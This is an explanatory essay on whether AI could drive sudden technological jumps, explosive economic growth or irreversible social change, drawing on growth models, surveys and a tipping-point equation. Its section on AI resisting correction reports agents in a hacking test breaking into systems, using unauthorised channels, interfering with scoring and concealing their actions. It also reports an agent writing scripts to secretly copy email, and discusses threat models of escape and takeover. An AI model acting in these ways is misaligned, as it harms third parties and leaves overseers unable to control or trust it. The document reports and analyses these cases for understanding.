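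*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities across 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of ships. These came from 63 events, ten of which caused discontinuities that were both large and robust. The paper discusses each of the ten and offers tentative explanations.

| Event | Record that jumped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a much faster trend in pyramid building |
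| The steamship SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | One celebrated engineer's ambition |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (two events) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | Cables replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Planes at last had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | New theory of design, and a very valuable crossing |
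| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of an object | Demand for a weapon to frighten a distant city |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | New physics, a chain reaction and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | An unpowered missile must be very fast to get that far |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | A newly discovered family of materials |

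Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes improved for sixteen years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. By the time one could, planes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Something similar could happen if AI agents gradually got better at research but still needed a person's help to finish every long project. No research would be fully automated until agents could finish a project alone, and by then they might be much faster than people.

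The comparison with nuclear weapons most worries people who expect a fast takeoff. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They also depended on a chain reaction with a threshold, as an intelligence explosion would. But fission released a form of energy that explosives had never used, and nobody has shown that AI research has a comparable untapped source of progress.

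The Great Eastern is a rare example of what happened when a trend pointed to infinity. The size of British warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve. It lost money, and around forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Real limits, such as the demand for giant ships, kept ship size from following the curve, much as Solomonoff expected would happen when an equation produces an infinity.

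Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. One might therefore expect further fast progress after a discontinuity instead of a return to the old trend. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

The study can't give the odds of a jump in AI because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Their finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump is therefore an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a looser standard and found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The first study included only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. Jumps were also more common in secondary features of products, such as the size of a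 ship, than in measures closer to the purpose of the work. This is evidence for smooth progress in AI, since companies compete hard to improve its main abilities.

The study is less reassuring than it looks because it measures sudden jumps in years of progress at the usual rate. When a record barely moves from year to year, ten years of progress may be a trivial gain. Ten years of AI progress at the current rate would be an upheaval. Even two years' worth arriving overnight could leave people badly unprepared, but AI Impacts would not have counted a jump that small.

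### Sudden on one scale, smooth on another

Exponential progress can look linear on a logarithmic scale, as with chess ratings, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes the same point about intelligence. A scale with an upper limit can remove a true singularity, but Ord points out that a logarithmic scale can't, because the logarithm of something that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

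If an AI system goes from making one mistake in every ten tasks to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, the number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%. If the system stopped making mistakes, the number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite, but the success rate would be 100%. The first mathematical description of a black hole similarly contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

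Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that an AI could complete tasks like those in the test perfectly, however long they were. The AI could still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. An infinite horizon also would not by itself shorten the generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not how fast it works.

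Tests with a maximum score can also show a sudden jump when the underlying ability has not jumped. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test was released in March. It later reported scores of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, a rise that looks almost vertical on a chart.

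Over a longer period that includes those months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at close to its usual rate. According to Epoch AI, it went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 a year since September 2024.

Steady improvement can produce both patterns. A model's score hardly changes as the model improves if the test is much too hard or much too easy for it, so nearly all the change comes in between. Suppose a model's odds on ARC-AGI-3 (the percentage it scores divided by the percentage it misses) triple every month. Starting from 0.5%, the score would be 4% after two months, 29% after four, 55% after five and 79% after six. The real scores are close to this path, although three scores are too few to establish that the improvement was steady.

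The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A careless comparison between set-ups could therefore make a change in testing conditions look like a leap in ability.

The index is smoother partly because it combines many tests, so a surge on one can offset a stall on another. This makes it more useful for tracking the general pace of progress but less useful for warning of a particular danger. If the ability to break into computer networks rose as ARC-AGI-3 scores did, a company that checked its models twice a year could find almost no sign of it in March and a serious threat in September.

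## From faster AI research to a faster economy

A company could double the pace of its AI research without visibly changing national income. For AI to transform the economy, better software has to increase the output of everything else, including food, housing and medical care. Ordinary automation also raises output, so tipping-point and singularity arguments differ from claims about automation only when automation changes how fast output grows.

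### One-off gains and lasting ones

In an economy that grows by 2% a year, AI might have a level effect, making the economy 10% more productive over ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. Or it might have a growth effect, raising growth to 3% for good.

| Year | Without AI | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

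After ten years the two economies are almost exactly the same size, so we can't tell from a decade of faster growth which effect is at work. In an explosion the growth rate would keep rising, but even with the growth effect in the table, it rises once and then stays constant.

A level effect can still produce explosive growth if it is large and quick. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. If AI made the economy a hundred times as productive over ten years, growth would average 58% a year. Over fifty years, the same gain would average just under 10% a year, about the pace of China's boom.

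### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. As their products get cheaper, people spend more of their money on things that have not. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on nursing. Productivity in manufacturing rises by 10% a year, while a nurse can look after only as many patients as before. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5%. How it changes after that depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between manufactured goods and nursing.

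| Year | Spending on goods, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Spending on goods, elasticity 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 23% | 2.3% | 92% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 99% | 9.9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls below 1% even though factories become more than a hundred times as productive in fifty years. People are much richer by then, but further improvements in manufacturing hardly matter to them. With an elasticity of 2, people readily replace nursing with goods, and growth approaches the pace of manufacturing, the faster industry.

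### Steady growth, or an explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (of Jones's equation), works out what this implies for AI. In its main model, the economy consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI gradually takes them over from people.

In one simulation, AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Eventually it does almost all of them, but growth settles at 2% a year and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. This happens because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive compared with the tasks machines have made cheap.

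The timetable for automation matters a great deal. The next table compares that pattern with one in which AI takes over 1% of the original tasks each year. For simplicity, the figures are based on an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machine labour for every task that AI can do. Halving the number of tasks left to people then doubles the workers on each and halves the number of tasks limiting output, so output quadruples.

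| Year | Tasks left if AI takes 1% of the remainder each year | Growth in the next year | Tasks left if AI takes 1% of the original tasks each year | Growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 50 | 61% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| 80 | 45% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| 90 | 40% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 95 | 38% | 2% | 5% | 56% |

For decades the second economy looks like an ordinary one with fairly strong growth. Most of the acceleration comes in the last twenty years, as AI removes the final bottlenecks. The economist William Nordhaus uses an aeroplane's crew to illustrate why the last worker matters so much. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

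Aghion and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In Type II, a finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Their results depend on which tasks AI does and how well tasks can replace one another.

| What AI takes over | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same fraction of remaining production tasks each year | Tasks are complements, and automation is the only technical progress | Steady growth |
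| Some research tasks, once | Tasks are complements, and ideas get harder to find | A level effect |
| The same fraction of remaining research tasks each year | As above | Steady growth, but faster than without AI |
| All production tasks | Technology keeps improving | Type I explosion |
| All research tasks | Ideas don't get harder to find too quickly | Type II explosion |
| Enough of both, but not all | The elasticity is 1, and the combined feedback is strong enough | Type II explosion |

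A Type I explosion happens because machines can make more machines without more workers. Output then depends only on the number of machines and how productive they are. Suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and technology improves by 2% a year. If each $100 of machinery produces $30 of output a year, the economy grows by 3%. Once technology has doubled that output to $60, growth is 9%, and after another doubling it is 21%. Each doubling takes about 35 years, so this kind of explosion could take most of a lifetime to become obvious.

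Automating research also speeds up technological progress. The table's condition is that β in Jones's equation is below 1. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, this is equivalent to requiring r to be above 1.

The last row is the most surprising, because it doesn't require full automation of either production or research. Suppose AI does half the tasks in both, and β is 0.5. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity follows if doubling the level of technology, with the same workers and machines, raises output by more than about 41%. Their published proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell corrected. The bigger weakness is the assumption that the elasticity is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers in the United States, which would make them complements.

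Aghion and colleagues also explain why growth could disappoint even after complete automation. One reason is the fishing-out effect, in which AI would be better at finding new ideas but "would not change what is in the pond". Another is that physical limits constrain some technologies. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations little room to improve. If physical tasks are essential, even an infinitely intelligent machine would add only modestly to output unless it also made those tasks more productive.

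### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of explosive growth in American economic data, and counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. If information capital can readily replace labour, it takes over a growing share of production. Growth then accelerates because the economy can also produce more information capital.

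In one simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year because output is growing faster than their share is shrinking.

Nordhaus first examined whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the fastest-improving products. Across 89 categories since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest came to make up a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have predicted. The shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus then ran six tests on the production side.

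| What an approaching singularity predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
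| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share has risen, though not lately for computers themselves | Passed |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | No broad speed-up | Failed |

The last test addresses the common excuse that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. Firms that use computers did not show the unexplained productivity gains they should have shown if computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded.

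Even the two passed tests gave Nordhaus little reason to expect a singularity soon. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If the recent trend continues, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach about 80% of all capital.

These dates are the weakest part of the study, because Nordhaus predicted them by extending a steady trend, even though the process is supposed to accelerate. The tests show that no explosion was under way by about 2014, but we can learn much less from them about the future, since growth in Nordhaus's simulation stays unremarkable for decades. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

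Nordhaus was also testing whether computers were replacing other inputs across the economy, which is a different process from the one that worried Hawking. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson pointed out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. AI systems could start improving themselves inside a few companies while all six indicators stayed flat.

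### Ten thousand years of growth

People who expect an explosion often point out that growth has sped up before. The economist Michael Kremer gave an explanation in 1993. When technology limits how many people the land can feed, a better technique allows a larger population, which then thinks of more techniques. In 2020 David Roodman fitted an equation with this kind of feedback to estimates of world output over thousands of years.

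The result is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. The equation therefore has a finite-time singularity, meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Supporters of this model argue that AI could return the world to its earlier hyperbolic growth.

One objection is that nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, and modern estimates rely on scattered evidence about population and living standards. With so few reliable points, it is hard to tell a smooth hyperbola from long periods of slow, steady growth separated by jumps, such as the arrival of farming. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there is reasonable debate about both the data and the fit.

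The other objection is that the curve stops fitting after about 1960. World output has doubled more than twice since then, so on the simplest hyperbolic curve its growth rate should have more than quadrupled, but the rate did not rise.

Supporters reply that growth stopped accelerating because richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, dates the end of the acceleration to this change, around 1900. If AI can do the work of people, extra output could pay for extra AI workers, which would restore the feedback between output and ideas.

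This is a good explanation of the slowdown, but it makes the historical record less useful as evidence. Even if the record suggests that more minds bring faster growth, the two sides disagree about whether AI systems will count as minds for this purpose, and the record can't settle that. The case for explosive growth therefore has to rest mainly on what AI can do and how much it costs.

### The dispute over explosive growth

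Davidson's report put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it depends on models working far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

They mainly argue that a whole economy needs less from research than an AI company with a fixed stock of computers does. Using estimates by Bloom and colleagues, they put r for the American economy at about 0.32, far below 1. But an economy run by AI can also build more machines and more AI workers. Doubling both doubles output, even with no new ideas. Doubling the research effort as well eventually makes technology about 25% better, so output rises by a factor of 2.5, which allows a larger expansion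 in the next round.

The argument allows for some scarcity. Suppose land or energy is scarce enough that doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by only 60%. With the 25% gain from research, output still doubles, which is just enough to keep growth steady. If scarcity is any worse, growth slows.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument requires no new technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can buy enormous numbers of them. In 2023 they estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output in machines and AI could grow by 30% a year. At ten times the price, it would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. Estimates of the brain's computing power easily vary by a factor of ten, although hardware gets cheaper every year. The $15,000 estimate also leaves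 out robot bodies, which many jobs would require.

They also argue that growth could be explosive without complete automation. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold. If they keep a quarter and the elasticity is about a third, output can rise at most eightfold, and growth would be explosive only if the whole change took less than eight years. Both figures generously assume unlimited AI labour. All the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, by their estimate.

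#### Regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu think government restrictions, such as limits on training AI or bans on its use in courts and hospitals, are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because they would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while any country that dropped them could become vastly richer. They compare the problem to controlling nuclear weapons, which has slowed their spread without stopping it. England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machines, but smugglers got both out.

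The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, which governments do fairly often. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition is more likely to delay growth than to prevent it, but spreading the same total gain over fifty years instead of fifteen would turn explosive growth into a long boom.

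#### Physical production

An economy of AI workers would still need land, energy and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently.

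These figures describe how large the economy could become, but not how quickly it could reach that size. As evidence on speed, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best year. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be twice as fast as that best year. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy factories that already existed elsewhere, while the world economy as a whole would have no such examples to copy.

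They also consider whether an unforeseen bottleneck might appear. Growth has become roughly thirty times faster since the first farming societies and has met one major new obstacle in that time, the fall in birth rates. From this single case, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another obstacle before growth becomes ten times faster again. They settle on a much lower figure because they know of no specific obstacle that looks severe enough.

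#### Human preferences

People may want a human nurse, teacher or priest even if a machine is just as good. Better AI can remove the other bottlenecks but not this one. If other goods and services can't easily replace these human services, they will take up a growing share of spending, as nursing did in the first half of the Baumol table, and growth will slow.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this objection underestimates AI that can do everything a person can. They have a point about quality, but people who pay to watch humans play chess already know that computers play better. Price may matter more. A parent who insists on a human tutor at twice the price of an AI tutor might accept the AI if the human cost a hundred times as much. Nobody can measure how people would choose at such price differences, because they have never faced them.

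#### Many unlikely obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu judge most objections "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, but several obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent it can together be likely to. If three independent obstacles each had a 20% chance of preventing it, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the obstacles are not independent, since many of them depend on how well AI can make up for whatever remains slow. If AI can do this easily, several objections fail together.

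*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers, but Jones considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed it up. He expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones and the more confident authors use much the same theory, so they differ mainly over how long the weak links will last.

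### Faster research without faster growth

An intelligence explosion in AI companies might not reach the rest of the economy for some time. The feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, while economic output depends on broad ones, such as the ability to run a building site or treat a patient.

Suppose an AI company's software doubles in efficiency after twelve months, then after six more, then after another three. The first doubling makes its AI 8% more useful to the wider economy, the second 4% and the third 2%. Research is accelerating, but the AI's usefulness to the wider economy still grows by about 8% a year. Gains could shrink like this if better algorithms were enough to improve AI at coding, but improving it at medicine or construction also took data that AI companies couldn't generate on their own computers.

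The world might then get remarkable mathematics, better software and perhaps new materials, while hospitals and builders worked much as before. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. So far, AI's economic effects lag far behind its test scores. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

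An acceleration confined to AI could still slow down if the rest of the economy didn't keep up. AI companies pay for computers with revenue and investors' money, and their revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If an industry began with 1% of world output and tripled every year while everything else stood still, it would be almost as large as the original economy after four years. Long before then, either AI would have to make the economy grow much faster or spending on AI would have to slow down. Software could keep improving for a while on existing computers, but the loop that turns revenue into more computers would weaken.

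### What forecasters expect

The most recent large survey of growth forecasts shows little sign that people expect an explosion soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collecting answers between October 2025 and February 2026.

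The median respondent in every group, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% in the long run. An extra half a percentage point a year would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade, close to what Aghion and Bunel calculated from savings on existing tasks.

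The respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), growth could then reach rates that the United States has not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be working. Those rates would still be well below 30% a year.

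The survey can't settle the dispute over explosive growth, because that dispute concerns the whole century and the respondents were thinking about the AI they expected by 2030. They also answered before most of the faster progress at AI companies in 2026. But their forecasts suggest that most people who have thought about the question, including those who build AI, expect several more years in which better AI adds to growth without making it explosive.

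## Why the change might be hard to reverse

Even if AI adds to growth without making it explosive, people may be unable to undo its effects. A social change that takes decades can still be irreversible, as with the law firms that stopped training young lawyers. Hawking's claim that AI would supersede people involved both speed and permanence, which need separate arguments.

### How a slow push can cause a jump

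The theory of dynamical systems is the mathematics of things that change over time under fixed rules. One of its standard examples of a tipping point is this equation:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and a is an adjustable outside push. The right-hand side is the speed at which x moves, so x rests wherever that side equals zero. With no push (a = 0), x can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The resting point at 0 is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. The other two are stable, because x returns to them after a small disturbance.

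Suppose x starts at the lower resting point, and someone slowly raises a and then slowly lowers it again.

| Push (a) | Where x rests while a is rising | Where x rests while a is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As a rises, x drifts until a passes about 0.385. The lower resting point then disappears, and x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Lowering a back to 0.38 does not reverse the jump. This lag, called hysteresis, lasts until a falls below −0.385, when x drops from 0.58 to −1.15.

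A tipping point requires neither a singularity nor an intelligence explosion. No quantity in this equation goes to infinity, and the push, a, does not have to accelerate. If a rose from zero by 0.01 a year, x would rise slowly from −1 to −0.58 over about 38 years and then jump.

People could reverse the jump only if they could lower *a* far enough. If *a* stood for the amount of AI in use, it could not go below zero, so *x* would stay at 1 even if everyone gave up AI.

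There is also some time to reverse the change just after a crosses the threshold. If a goes from 0.38 to 0.40 and stays there, x takes about eleven units of time to move from −0.63 to −0.34. Lowering a to 0.30 would bring x back only before that point. After it, x covers most of the remaining distance in under four units.

The equation illustrates hysteresis and is not a model of AI. Nobody has measured x or a for a society, and other equations behave differently. With dx/dt = a − x, for example, each value of a has only one resting point, so undoing the push always undoes the change. Anyone who claims that AI would carry society past a tipping point therefore has to name a process that would keep society in its new state.

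### AI systems that resist correction

People normally correct a faulty AI system by retraining it or switching it off. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could stop working. A system with the wrong goals might "poison" the development of its successors, so replacing it would not remove the fault. Copies of a system might also run on computers its operators do not control, so shutting down the known copies would leave others running. They add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI to oversee other AI.

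In the best-known failure of containment, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what happened. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

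The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the test tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test, and some tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the public a source besides OpenAI, based on six days at the company. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

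The incident shows that agents can cross boundaries together during a task as ordinary as an exam, without seeking power, and that their operator may be slow to notice. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI shut the agents down once it found out, so the incident does not show that people were unable to stop them. A United Nations scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for some days, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell had reason to call this a significant loss of control. But the loss was temporary, and the argument for irreversibility depends on a lasting one.

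Correction might get harder if developers can't tell where a fault came from, because they then can't be confident of keeping it out of the next model. In a smaller case, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, but it isn't sure.

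Researchers disagree about the remedy. Those who see mainly a failure of alignment worry that agents will learn to hide their reasoning, while many security experts blame the company for neglecting basic precautions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The two views are compatible, since better security might have stopped these agents but might not stop later ones.

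### A lead that nobody can challenge

A change can also become permanent if the people who benefit from it can stop everyone else from reversing it. This could happen even if AI systems obeyed their owners perfectly. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

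Within a country, even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did their work, a ruler would need far fewer people's cooperation to seize power, and fewer people could end that rule later. Better surveillance would also help a government stop protests before they grew.

The evidence is indirect. Political scientists have studied "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite these states as evidence that governments listen less to people whose money they do not need. Oil revenue did not save Iran's shah, who fell in 1979 partly because oil workers went on strike. His fall supports the broader theory that rulers are constrained by the people they depend on, because he still needed those workers. AI that could run the oil fields would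 have removed their leverage.

A lead may also be short. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. At today's pace of progress, a few months is little time to entrench a regime, but it could be enough during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. The argument from entrenched power therefore depends on speed more than the other two arguments do, at least where one country or company overtakes the rest. Speed matters less where a government slowly automates its police, because it needs a lead only over its own citizens.

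### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to take over. They observe that these institutions now serve people tolerably well, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to do the work. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

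Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People buy coffee with their wages, so others can make money growing and selling it. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals that did not. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, such as those of young lawyers, which would make AI even harder to do without.

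The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

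Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to rescue another could just move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs them for revenue. If it later cut the payments, they could not threaten to stop working. Musk's "universal high income" has this weakness.

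#### What would prevent a return

In the past, even the most brutal systems relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would end this reliance and so remove the last check on such systems. By the time people wanted to reverse the change, they might lack the income, skills and bargaining power to do it. Any country that gave up AI on its own would also fall behind the others.

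"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The relative kind would be hard to notice. In one simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only shortly before it takes over the last ones, so people watching wages for a warning would see no sign of trouble until late in the process.

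Kulveit and colleagues base their case on history and reasoning about incentives, with almost no measurement. They describe labour's share of GDP as remarkably stable for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's finding that capital's share has risen since 2000. The drop in hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI is what we would expect to see if firms were starting to invest less in human skills, but it is small and firms could still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose better indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI, but nobody has long-run data on either.

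*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, examines this scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled just short of doing every task, workers might keep most of the income, as in the simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, and people who do essential work could strike. The economic part of the argument would then largely fail, though governments might still have automated their police.

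The claim that the change would be permanent is the weakest part of the argument. Citizens who still had real elections and a human army could vote to restore human work, at some cost in income. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that this cost would keep rising until voters refused to pay it, or that elections would lose their real power before voters could use them this way. Both outcomes are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that either is likely. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, which is troubling if the process is real.

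### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is minor.

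#### Slow diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the making of products, and both from diffusion, the process by which a whole society learns to use them. It argues that risks and benefits come mostly from use, so faster invention would not by itself speed up either. It cites a review of about fifty applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most of which relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution is one reason newer methods have not replaced them. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use, because it had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

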